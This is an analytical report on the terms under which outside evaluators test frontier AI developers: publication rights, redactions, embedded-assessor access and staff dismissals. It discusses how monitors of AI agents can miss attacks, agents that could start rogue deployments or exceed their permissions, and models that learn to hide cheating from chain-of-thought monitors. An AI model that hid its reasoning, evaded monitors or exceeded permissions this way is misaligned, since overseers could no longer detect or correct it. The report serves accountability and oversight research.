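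This would be better than a general statement that access is too risky, because a tester could see which risk worried the developer and offer a control. The severity ratings are only indicative, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete. The list mainly concerns people who steal, alter or misuse a model. The incidents of 2026 are a reason to also ask what the model might do to people who have nothing to do with the test. The framework also leaves out government regulators, so it would not settle every dispute involving a state tester.

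### When a security reason is genuine

A developer can cite security to refuse almost any request, and it often cannot publish the details that would prove its case. Outsiders can still examine whether the stated security concern explains the decision.

A genuine security objection usually names a risk that the tester could reduce. In the hypothetical test described earlier, the tester answered the developer's objection about insecure servers by offering to run the unfiltered model on the developer's own machines. If the developer still refuses, it needs another reason, such as a lack of staff before the launch, and it should give that reason instead of continuing to cite security.

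A restriction on outside testers is harder to explain as a way of avoiding scrutiny if the developer also applies it to its own employees, because it then limits the developer's own work. Anthropic paused its own hacking tests as well as those of outsiders. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said that its researchers could not use the model METR had been unable to run. A rule that applied only to outsiders would need more explanation, but it would not necessarily be a pretext, because a developer can supervise its own staff more closely.

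A third kind of evidence is what the developer does once the tester has met its conditions. Anthropic did well here because it published its conditions and allowed outside tests to resume once they were in place. However, it has not said which testers agreed, whether any refused, or whether any model missed an outside hacking test during the pause. A list of the affected tests, with their original and new dates, would answer most of these questions and seems unlikely to help an attacker once the models were public.

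Some refusals have more than one motive. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for the company's deletions from METR's November report on Anthropic's AI research. He said the information was commercially sensitive, and that publishing it would risk giving other developers a roadmap for moving faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the deletions make METR's work harder to check.

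The safety reason is plausible, and Anthropic let METR see the evidence and publish a table of the important items it could and could not discuss. But Anthropic would have wanted to delete the same passages if it had cared only about staying ahead of its competitors, so the deletions are weak evidence of which motive mattered more. A specialist with no stake in either company could read the full report and judge how much each deleted passage would help another developer. If many of them would be of little use to a competitor, neither of McCandlish's reasons would explain why Anthropic removed them.

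## Who decides what testers may publish?

How freely a tester can write depends on whether the developer has the right to approve the text, remove certain facts, or only read it in advance. Anthropic deleted evidence from METR's November report, but METR could still publish its main conclusion. Under other agreements, a developer can block the whole report.

### From approval to notice

A developer has the most control when testers need its consent to publish anything. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything a tester discovers by using them. A tester's own measurements are therefore confidential until the model is public. One excerpt requires testers to get OpenAI's approval before publishing, whether or not the model is public. Another ends the duty of confidentiality after two years,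 except for trade secrets.

METR agreed that OpenAI's communications and legal team would have to approve its post about its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential information, and the review did not lead METR to change any conclusions or soften anything in the post. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it told readers not to treat the test as robust formal oversight.

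Requiring developers' approval for reports can mislead the public even if developers alter nothing and every published sentence is true. Suppose testers examine ten models and find serious problems in three, and the developers block two of those three reports. The public then sees eight reports, one of them unfavourable, so serious problems appear to affect 12.5% of models instead of 30%. METR does not accuse OpenAI of blocking anything, but outsiders would not normally learn of a blocked report.

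Under a redaction clause, the developer can remove confidential facts and the tester decides the rest. The redacted text can still be more reassuring than the original. If a tester writes that a developer monitors 30% of its agents' work and the developer removes the figure, readers learn only that the developer monitors its agents.

Whether testers can disclose a developer's redactions also matters, because if they can't, readers can't tell a redacted summary from a complete one. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the two nonprofits agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the testers could not independently disclose the redactions.

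If testers only have to give notice, the developer sees the draft but cannot change it. The developer can still send comments, and a tester who hopes to return next year may soften the wording without being asked.

METR worked with OpenAI under three publication arrangements in the summer of 2026. It needed OpenAI's approval to publish its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. It could not disclose the redactions to its monitoring review, but it could discuss those to its Hugging Face investigation. Readers therefore need to check the terms of each report, even when they trust the tester.

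### METR's report on four companies

Among the 2026 cases, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closest to notice-only publication. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chain of thought, and information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR sorted its evidence into means (what harm agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to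 make one highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as notice, and made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

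METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that required approval. In a progress report for its supporters, METR (2026) added that the broad analysis and deep access had let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed.

But METR also said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies appear in the report, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth started and withdrew. If the company with the weakest monitoring had left, METR's findings about the others could have been accurate and still made the industry look safer than it was.

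The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it called subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. When findings are anonymous, readers may learn that one company has a weak safeguard without learning which company to question about it.

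METR was unusually open about its incentives. It depends on good relations with the companies and admitted that this had affected the pilot's design, including the silent exit. For the same reason, it set a relatively high bar for resisting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

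Leaving out weak and marginal claims is ordinary editing. The high bar for resisting redactions is more troubling, because METR presumably accepted some deletions it would have opposed if it hadn't needed the company's goodwill. Avoiding comparisons between companies also reduced the pressure on whichever one had the worst safeguards. Four competitors might have refused to take part on stricter terms, so METR may have had to choose between this report and none. METR stands by its conclusions but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

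### The negotiations of October 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Both companies were planning to host embedded evaluators, outside testers working inside the developer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards existed for how such evaluators should report their findings, so each company had to negotiate terms with its testers.

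Two unnamed people familiar with those talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. The sources said both companies wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have evolved by 8 October.

Reuters also saw a contract with wording that AI companies already use with some evaluation firms. The wording can bar a firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, which technology companies typically demand of the firms they work with. A developer can use such a clause to keep facts out of a report, but the clause does not confirm that either company was asking for control over the report's conclusions.

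Anthropic replied that the sources' description was not accurate for *all* of its discussions, so it may have been accurate for some. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with the company.

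OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It described its standard practice as redacting confidential information and letting evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The Hugging Face investigation fits this description, but the GPT-5.6 Sol test and the monitoring review do not. OpenAI may have changed its practice since the summer. METR and Redwood Research said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

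The testers had also been making public demands. On 30 September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic changed its position during these weeks, but the public record does not establish whether the testers' demands, the press inquiries or something else persuaded it.

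### The terms that followed

Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026, and Reuters reported that the company was developing three tiers of access with different publication rights. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The publication terms for two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, are partly public.

| Agreement | Does the tester need approval to publish? | What can the developer keep out? | Can the tester object in public? |
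|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tier 1 (SecureBio) | Yes | Anything, by refusing approval | Not public |
| Anthropic, tier 2 | No | Material it has a right to redact | Yes |
| Anthropic, tier 3 (METR) | No | Material in narrow categories | Yes, without revealing what is missing |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Not for its conclusions | Confidential information, including supporting evidence | Yes, by explaining how a redaction affects its conclusions |
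| OpenAI, Transluce | Not public | Results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Not public |

SecureBio's position in the first tier is a little surprising, because it does not normally let developers remove unfavourable results. It has either made an exception or received an assurance that is not public. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. This gives SecureBio a reason to avoid offending Anthropic in the current review, which Anthropic can block.

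METR has much stronger rights. Anthropic cannot veto its findings about risks, incidents or company practices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the redaction categories are fixed in advance, which makes it harder for Anthropic to invent a reason for a redaction after seeing an unwelcome draft. METR also promised that its report would describe the scope of its work, its access and other limitations, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

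Apollo Research will publish two reports on OpenAI, one about training incentives and the other about evaluations, internal use and whether anyone could detect a model working against its developer. It can list the questions it could not assess. In its announcement, quoted by thezvi, Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) also reports that Apollo can publish independent conclusions while OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence.

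The promise about unfavourable findings would be hard to enforce. An embarrassing fact about how OpenAI trained a model is almost certainly also confidential, so OpenAI could usually give a legitimate reason for removing it. Apollo's right to explain the effect of each redaction is probably the better protection, since Apollo can use it without proving OpenAI's motive.

Transluce will assess whether OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour are good enough. thezvi reports that Transluce cannot share results about internal-only models with the public. This restriction matches the broad definition of confidential information in OpenAI's earlier contracts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that public reporting from independent assessments "can give people a clearer view" of how AI companies manage risk. Transluce cannot provide that view for the internal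 models, and people outside the company cannot use those models to form their own opinion. A clause allowing publication once OpenAI releases a model would at least limit the delay.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but also plans to publish some findings.

### What employees say

Apollo agreed to publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI confirmed that it has a process for providing statements about what assessors learn informally, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

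Such a rule makes sense because an employee may repeat a rumour or know only part of the story, while a company that attests to a statement takes responsibility for it. The company can still be wrong, as Anthropic was about training pressure in 2025.

But employees' accounts are most useful when no document records the same information. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety check to meet a deadline. The logs may show that nobody ran the check, but not why. OpenAI would have to confirm an embarrassing explanation before Apollo could publish it. Asking for confirmation might also reveal who had talked, so employees may be more careful about what they say.

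### How much control the companies' reasons justify

Developers have three main reasons for wanting control over what testers publish. Anthropic says some safety-relevant information is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Some information could also help malicious actors. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals.

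METR agrees with part of this. In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that it is very reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive information that a tester might disclose by accident. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post for the international network of government testing institutes, also advises evaluators to withhold data on weapons and cyberattacks, methods for defeating safeguards, and test questions that could end up in a model's training data.

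Control over a report does not resolve the worry about staff, who could still remember secrets. Other measures address that worry without requiring control over what METR writes. Reuters learned that company employees could observe the embedded team, and that an evaluator embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time. Clubic reports that METR's team at Anthropic is kept separate even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic also normally withholds the architecture of its models from the team.

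Marc Warner, who runs Faculty, Accenture's AI business and one of Anthropic's evaluators, told Reuters that a report is useful only if people can trust it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, pointed out that developers can influence a report because they can control the access evaluators depend on. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as a trade secret can also be relevant to judging a model's risk.

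The companies' reasons support a right to remove particular facts, but they seem to give much weaker support for a right to block conclusions. A tester can write that the risk is higher than the company claims without revealing how to build the model. Anthropic is right that a new evaluator may misread internal data, but it could address this by commenting on the draft and publishing a reply.

A complete ban on redactions, though, would probably lead developers to show testers less, and testers might then miss problems altogether. The difficult cases are those in which a tester has seen the evidence but cannot publish it.

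### What a redaction statement can do

METR has tried to handle these cases by telling readers about the redactions. In its review of the pilot sabotage report, METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the redactions by four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons. The Frontier Risk Report instead has one sentence, similar to one in the Hugging Face report, stating that METR has noted every redaction important to its conclusions.

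When METR states whether a developer removed anything important from a report, readers can worry less about minor deletions, and the developer knows that the public will hear about important ones. But readers still have to trust METR's judgment of what is important, and METR conceded in the Frontier Risk Report that its relations with the companies affected that judgment. The statement also covers only what the tester wanted to publish and could not, so it leaves out questions outside the agreed scope and sentences that the tester decided not to write.

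Even an honest and complete statement cannot replace missing evidence. Suppose a tester plants 50 attacks to check a company's monitoring of its AI agents, and the monitor catches 48, or 96%. The tester then finds that 40% of the agents' work is in a new compressed format that the monitor cannot read. If attacks are equally likely in both formats, the monitor would catch only about 58% of them (0.6 × 96%). The format makes the agents much cheaper to run, so the company regards its existence as a trade secret.

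Under an approval clause, the company could let the tester publish only that the monitor caught 48 of the 50 attacks in the activity it checks. This is true, and most readers would conclude that the monitor works well. Under a redaction clause, the tester could add that the monitor would miss many attacks, but the company could reply that the tester itself measured a 96% catch rate.

A redaction statement would help, because readers would know that the company had removed a fact important to the tester's conclusion. They still could not tell whether the monitor missed 10% of attacks or 60%. Under the rule that Apollo accepted, a tester who had only an engineer's word for the 40% figure also could not publish it without an attestation or independent evidence.

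The tester could offer to publish a range, saying that the monitor would catch between half and two-thirds of all attacks. A competitor could work out from this that the monitor cannot read roughly 31% to 48% of the activity, but not why. The company could also let a government institute see the full evidence and state whether it agreed with the tester. ISED similarly recommends giving trusted bodies more sensitive information than the public receives. If the company rejected both options, its need to protect the compressed format would no longer be a convincing explanation.

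## How far do the 2026 agreements match the promise of employee-level access?

A right to publish helps testers little if they never see the important evidence. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside testers work inside the companies with roughly the access employees have. Both companies have since announced agreements. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to the promise, at least as Anthropic describes it. OpenAI's four agreements fall well short of it, although they go further than most earlier testing.

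### What the companies promised

On 12 September, Dario Amodei wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and that they were key to verifying whether developers follow their stated safety practices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes this as a commitment to an ongoing arrangement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge for his company that day and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

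The word "employee" is imprecise because a company's salespeople and its safety researchers can have access to very different files. Charnock and colleagues are more specific. They say embedded evaluators should have access to systems, staff and non-public information comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers, who work on making models follow their developers' intentions. Evaluators should also get anything else they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them. It is hard to see what "employee-like" could mean without a comparison to employees who do similar work, though Altman did not write this definition and OpenAI could reply that he meant something looser.

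The White House accord of 29 September is much less demanding. It is one page long and encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in CNBC, 2026). It sets no level of access, so a company could probably satisfy it by having an accounting firm review its documents once a year. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

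### Two trials before the promises

Both companies had already tried something similar on a small scale. In March 2026 Anthropic let one METR employee spend three weeks attacking part of its system for monitoring AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report on the exercise (METR, 2026). Only some of METR's own staff received a copy, which was redacted. METR published more detailed findings in May. According to 4o4-ai, a website that summarised METR's post, Anthropic has since patched some of the vulnerabilities, and none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

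OpenAI's trial lasted from 21 July to 11 August, and METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. Reuters reports that the researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI later told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published a summary in October. Their results describe the monitoring system as it was on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the trial.

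By these accounts, both developers acted on what the testers found. Acting on such findings is easier than acting on criticism of a risk report, since a company gains nothing from leaving a known gap in its own monitoring. The trials were also tiny, with three weeks of one person's work at Anthropic and six person-weeks at OpenAI. METR presented the Anthropic exercise partly as a way to develop good practice for embedding outside testers, so the September promises had some precedent.

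### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's essay. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems "roughly equivalent" to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Charnock and colleagues use almost the same comparison in their definition. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information (mainly confidential communication with lawyers) or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

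Keeping customer data private is reasonable. The exception for legal advice is also normal, though it could become a problem after a serious incident if Anthropic's lawyers directed the internal investigation and the company treated the findings as privileged.

Excluding model architecture is more likely to affect METR's work. When METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be low-risk in 2025, it did so partly because the model's architecture had no risk-critical changes. A new architecture could, for example, let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers that people cannot read, which would make its chain of thought weaker evidence of what it intends. METR might notice the effects of such a change in the model's behaviour, but it would have to rely on Anthropic to explain the cause.

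Almost all of this comes from Anthropic's own description, and METR did not immediately comment to Reuters. Reuters does not report whether the METR team can read Anthropic's internal messages or approach any employee it likes. METR has promised an account of its access, which should show whether "roughly equivalent" was accurate.

Anthropic acknowledges that its other agreements are much narrower. SecureBio, which published a pilot review of the previous risk report, is reviewing only one chapter of the August one. Anthropic's work with Faculty, announced in September, covers model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended, but it is at an early stage. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face.

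So only METR, a specialist in loss of control, has anything like employee-level access. SecureBio would be the organisation most likely to understand an important warning about biology in Anthropic's internal records, but under its current terms it might never see the warning.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* appeared on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge. It names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. OpenAI says they get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. The resources it lists include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers.

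METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample relevant checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), records of what the model did in training and tests, and OpenAI's monitoring records. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

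Apollo Research has the largest commitment of time that is public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. It will test four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
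- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would give them away if they did.

OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones, and relevant training data, test results and records of behaviour that its monitors flagged. But Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". An employee doing the same research would presumably face some of these limits too, though probably less often.

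If all six people work full-time, four months comes to about 100 person-weeks. That is roughly 17 times as much work as the summer monitoring exercise and far more than the 18 person-days spent on site in the Hugging Face investigation, so the agreement with Apollo largely addresses the criticism that the investigation was too small.

Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December, to examine the tests OpenAI uses to find deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in models after their main training. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their unedited chains of thought. Transluce can also read selected tests, many transcripts, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security,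 confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems.

Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If OpenAI follows through, this could become one of the best public records of how a developer responds to testers, because earlier test reports mostly listed the access testers received but left out what they had wanted.

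Transluce has editorial control over its report, apart from redactions and the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend this kind of escalation to a board. Escalation gives people other than OpenAI's managers a chance to act on findings that the public cannot read.

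Goodfire's agreement differs from the others in its purpose, which is to help OpenAI monitor training runs and fix undesired behaviour. Goodfire's researchers will use their software to study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, and may well see more of them than anyone else on the list. But they will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. It could make the models safer without telling the public much about how safe they are.

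| Agreement | What the testers examine | Known terms | Compared with an employee's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Six people with office space and company hardware | Close, except for model architecture |
| Anthropic, SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope, with possible expansion later | Far below |
| Anthropic, Faculty | Models, safeguards and model behaviour | Early stage, with limited access | Below |
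| OpenAI, METR | One large training run, and possibly monitoring later | METR sets priorities within the run | Potentially detailed, but only for one run |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people, four months, approved staff | Below, though broader than the other three |
| OpenAI, Transluce | OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with a team that OpenAI approves | Not comparable, according to Transluce |
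| OpenAI, Goodfire | The inner workings of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Possibly deep, but with a different purpose |

The right-hand column of the table is a judgment, except in Transluce's row. Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. This is strong evidence that OpenAI has not yet kept the promise, because Transluce had accepted the terms and had no obvious reason to make them sound worse than they were.

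The agreements also leave out some important subjects. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions that limit those agents, and model alignment. OpenAI's agreements cover alignment fairly well. Apollo will examine some of the monitoring, and METR may examine more of it later. None of the four agreements includes a general assessment of what OpenAI's agents have permission to do, although the agents had gone well beyond their permissions in July.

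As thezvi also pointed out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had given that kind of check as the purpose of embedded evaluators. A tester could find that a monitor works without learning whether staff respond to its alerts. Anthropic's agreement seems better in this respect because it expressly protects METR's findings about the company's practices.

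### METR's proposal and OpenAI's narrower scope

In October METR published a three-part proposal for assessing the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. The first part, on alignment, would analyse incidents inside a company and examine whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. The second, on control, would assess whether a company's agents could cause serious harm without anyone catching them. The third would measure how much AI speeds up the development of better AI.

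OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope it had agreed with METR was "less expansive" than the alignment part, which "envisions a broad survey of misalignment". It deserves some credit for disclosing this, since readers would otherwise have had to compare the two documents themselves. The agreement is still much narrower, because METR will study one training run, whereas a survey of incidents would start from everything the company knows has gone wrong, in any model and at any stage. METR may therefore learn a great deal about that run and nothing about a worse incident involving another model.

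Even so, the training run is useful to study. METR's Hugging Face investigation had not covered how the behaviour arose in training. By comparing checkpoints, METR could see when a bad habit first appeared, whether rewards then strengthened it, and whether it later disappeared or only became harder to see. Suppose a model admits in its chain of thought to cheating on 5% of tasks at one checkpoint and on 0.5% at a later one. If METR examines the model's actions and finds cheating on 5% of tasks both times, then training has made the model hide its cheating, a change that OpenAI's own monitors might have recorded as a tenfold improvement.

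METR also wanted experimenters to have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, ideally including the training code and the company's simulation tools. Mother Jones contrasts this with OpenAI's statement that METR will work within "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements". That phrase could cover either generous or very limited access. The access OpenAI lists for METR consists of models and records. METR can use these to study what happened in the run, but it would need the training tools to change one condition and see whether the model turned out differently.

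OpenAI's agreements do not include an assessment of how much AI is speeding up its research. METR's November report on that question at Anthropic found much faster progress in the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid similar attention, or it may have considered alignment more urgent after the summer's incidents, but the order of the work is not enough to tell which.

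### Talking to staff

An employee learns a lot from talking to colleagues. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI draws up a list of staff the team can speak to. If anyone else at the company gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She presumably meant Apollo and Transluce, since OpenAI mentions "researchers who can provide context" in its descriptions of both. She added that none of the assessors could use OpenAI's Slack, where staff discuss their work.

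Suppose an Apollo researcher notices that a monitor produced no alerts for a week. An OpenAI employee could ask about it on Slack and might hear within an hour, from an engineer on another team, that someone had switched the monitor off to save computing power. The Apollo researcher can ask the people on the list, who may not know. To reach the engineer, Apollo would need OpenAI's permission and would probably have to explain what it was looking for.

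OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. It also has legitimate reasons for keeping a list, since messages and casual conversations can reveal product plans or personal matters unrelated to safety. But the list makes Apollo less likely to hear about a problem it did not already suspect. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots". As a compromise, OpenAI could give assessors access only to the Slack channels about safety and the training runs they are studying.

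### The three dismissals

Rules about which employees assessors can approach matter less if employees are afraid to talk. In October, while negotiating its agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. A spokesperson told CNBC the reason was "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of the researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

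Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this characterisation. It said it was committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

Both explanations for the dismissals could be true, since an employee who shares a document because an evaluator needs it may still break a company rule. Public evidence does not show what information the three researchers accessed or shared, who received it, or whether they had permission. It also does not show whether OpenAI treats similar breaches the same way when no evaluator is involved. Without those facts, outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair, and should not assume that OpenAI wanted to punish cooperation with testers.

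The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to assessors even if they were justified. A researcher who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information may decide it is safer to tell an assessor as little as possible. Balesni's report of such fear is second-hand and comes from someone in a dispute with the company, but the reaction he describes would be natural. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing a rule that staff may discuss safety with approved assessors, with clear examples of what they must not share. The private interviews METR proposed would also help, as long as the company did not learn who said what.

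### A retreat or a first phase?

The three dismissed researchers see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. They argue the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. Balesni recalls that outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access and scope the week he left. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening at all after Altman's public commitment, and he says nobody had a good answer.

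Other critics point to how OpenAI justified the programme. It said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord and, according to thezvi, did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. The agreements easily meet the accord's loose wording, so by citing the accord OpenAI avoided a comparison with Altman's pledge, which is harder to meet. It may also have cited the accord simply because it was the more formal document.

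Mother Jones went further, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say on so much or offer each assessor different terms. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations. The objection to different terms seems weak, since a six-week review of OpenAI's tests does not need the same access as a four-month search for subversion. The objection to OpenAI's final say is stronger, and it also applies to Anthropic, which likewise chose its evaluators and decided what was off limits.

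OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila said there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expected to "deepen these relationships over time". Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The planned follow-ups support OpenAI's description of a first phase. OpenAI and Transluce plan an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models, deeper access to the tests, and information on how the results influence release decisions. But Transluce says the details are not final, and the second METR assessment still depends on an agreement about scope.

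The lack of standards is a poor excuse for the gap, because Anthropic faced the same lack and still gave six METR employees much broader access a month earlier. Charnock and colleagues had also published a detailed definition in September, and METR had published its proposal in October. OpenAI could argue more convincingly that it is still repairing its systems after the summer's incidents and cannot safely admit many outsiders at once, but that would be a reason for delay, and Altman's pledge would still stand.

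OpenAI had therefore not kept the promise by late November, but it is too early to say that it has abandoned it. thezvi and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, both take roughly this position. They welcome the four assessments as reasonable collaborations with credible partners but insist that they are not what Altman promised. They disagree with ITPro about how voluntarily OpenAI acted. thezvi wrote that nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything, whereas ITPro wrote that political pressure had forced it to act and noted that California had sued the company the same week. OpenAI's reference to the accord is consistent with political pressure, but it does not show that the company would have done less without that pressure.

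### The other developers

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not appear to have announced comparable agreements by late November. Google and Meta gave METR access to internal models for its four-company assessment in February and March. That required considerable trust, but it did not put outside staff inside the companies to investigate directly. NDTV Profit (2026) listed Google, Meta and xAI, but not Microsoft, among the six signatories of the White House accord. The other three were Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI.

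Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support for embedded assessments. xAI has also given METR some access and free use of its models. Neither chief executive has committed to a date, a named evaluator or a level of access, so outsiders cannot yet check whether the companies have followed through.

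## How do money, selection and law affect testers' independence?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose every organisation they admitted in the autumn of 2026, and they can choose others next year. A tester that wants to be invited back has a reason to be easy to work with, and a stronger one if the developer also pays it. This can weaken a test even if everyone is honest. A tester that expects a request to be refused may not make it, and the developer then looks responsive partly because the tester asked for little.

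Suppose a tester needs ten changes to a protocol, asks for all of them and gets six, so the developer has granted 60% of the requests. Another tester with the same needs asks only for the five changes it expects to get, and gets all five. In the second case the developer has granted 100% of the requests, although it agreed to fewer changes and the test was worse.

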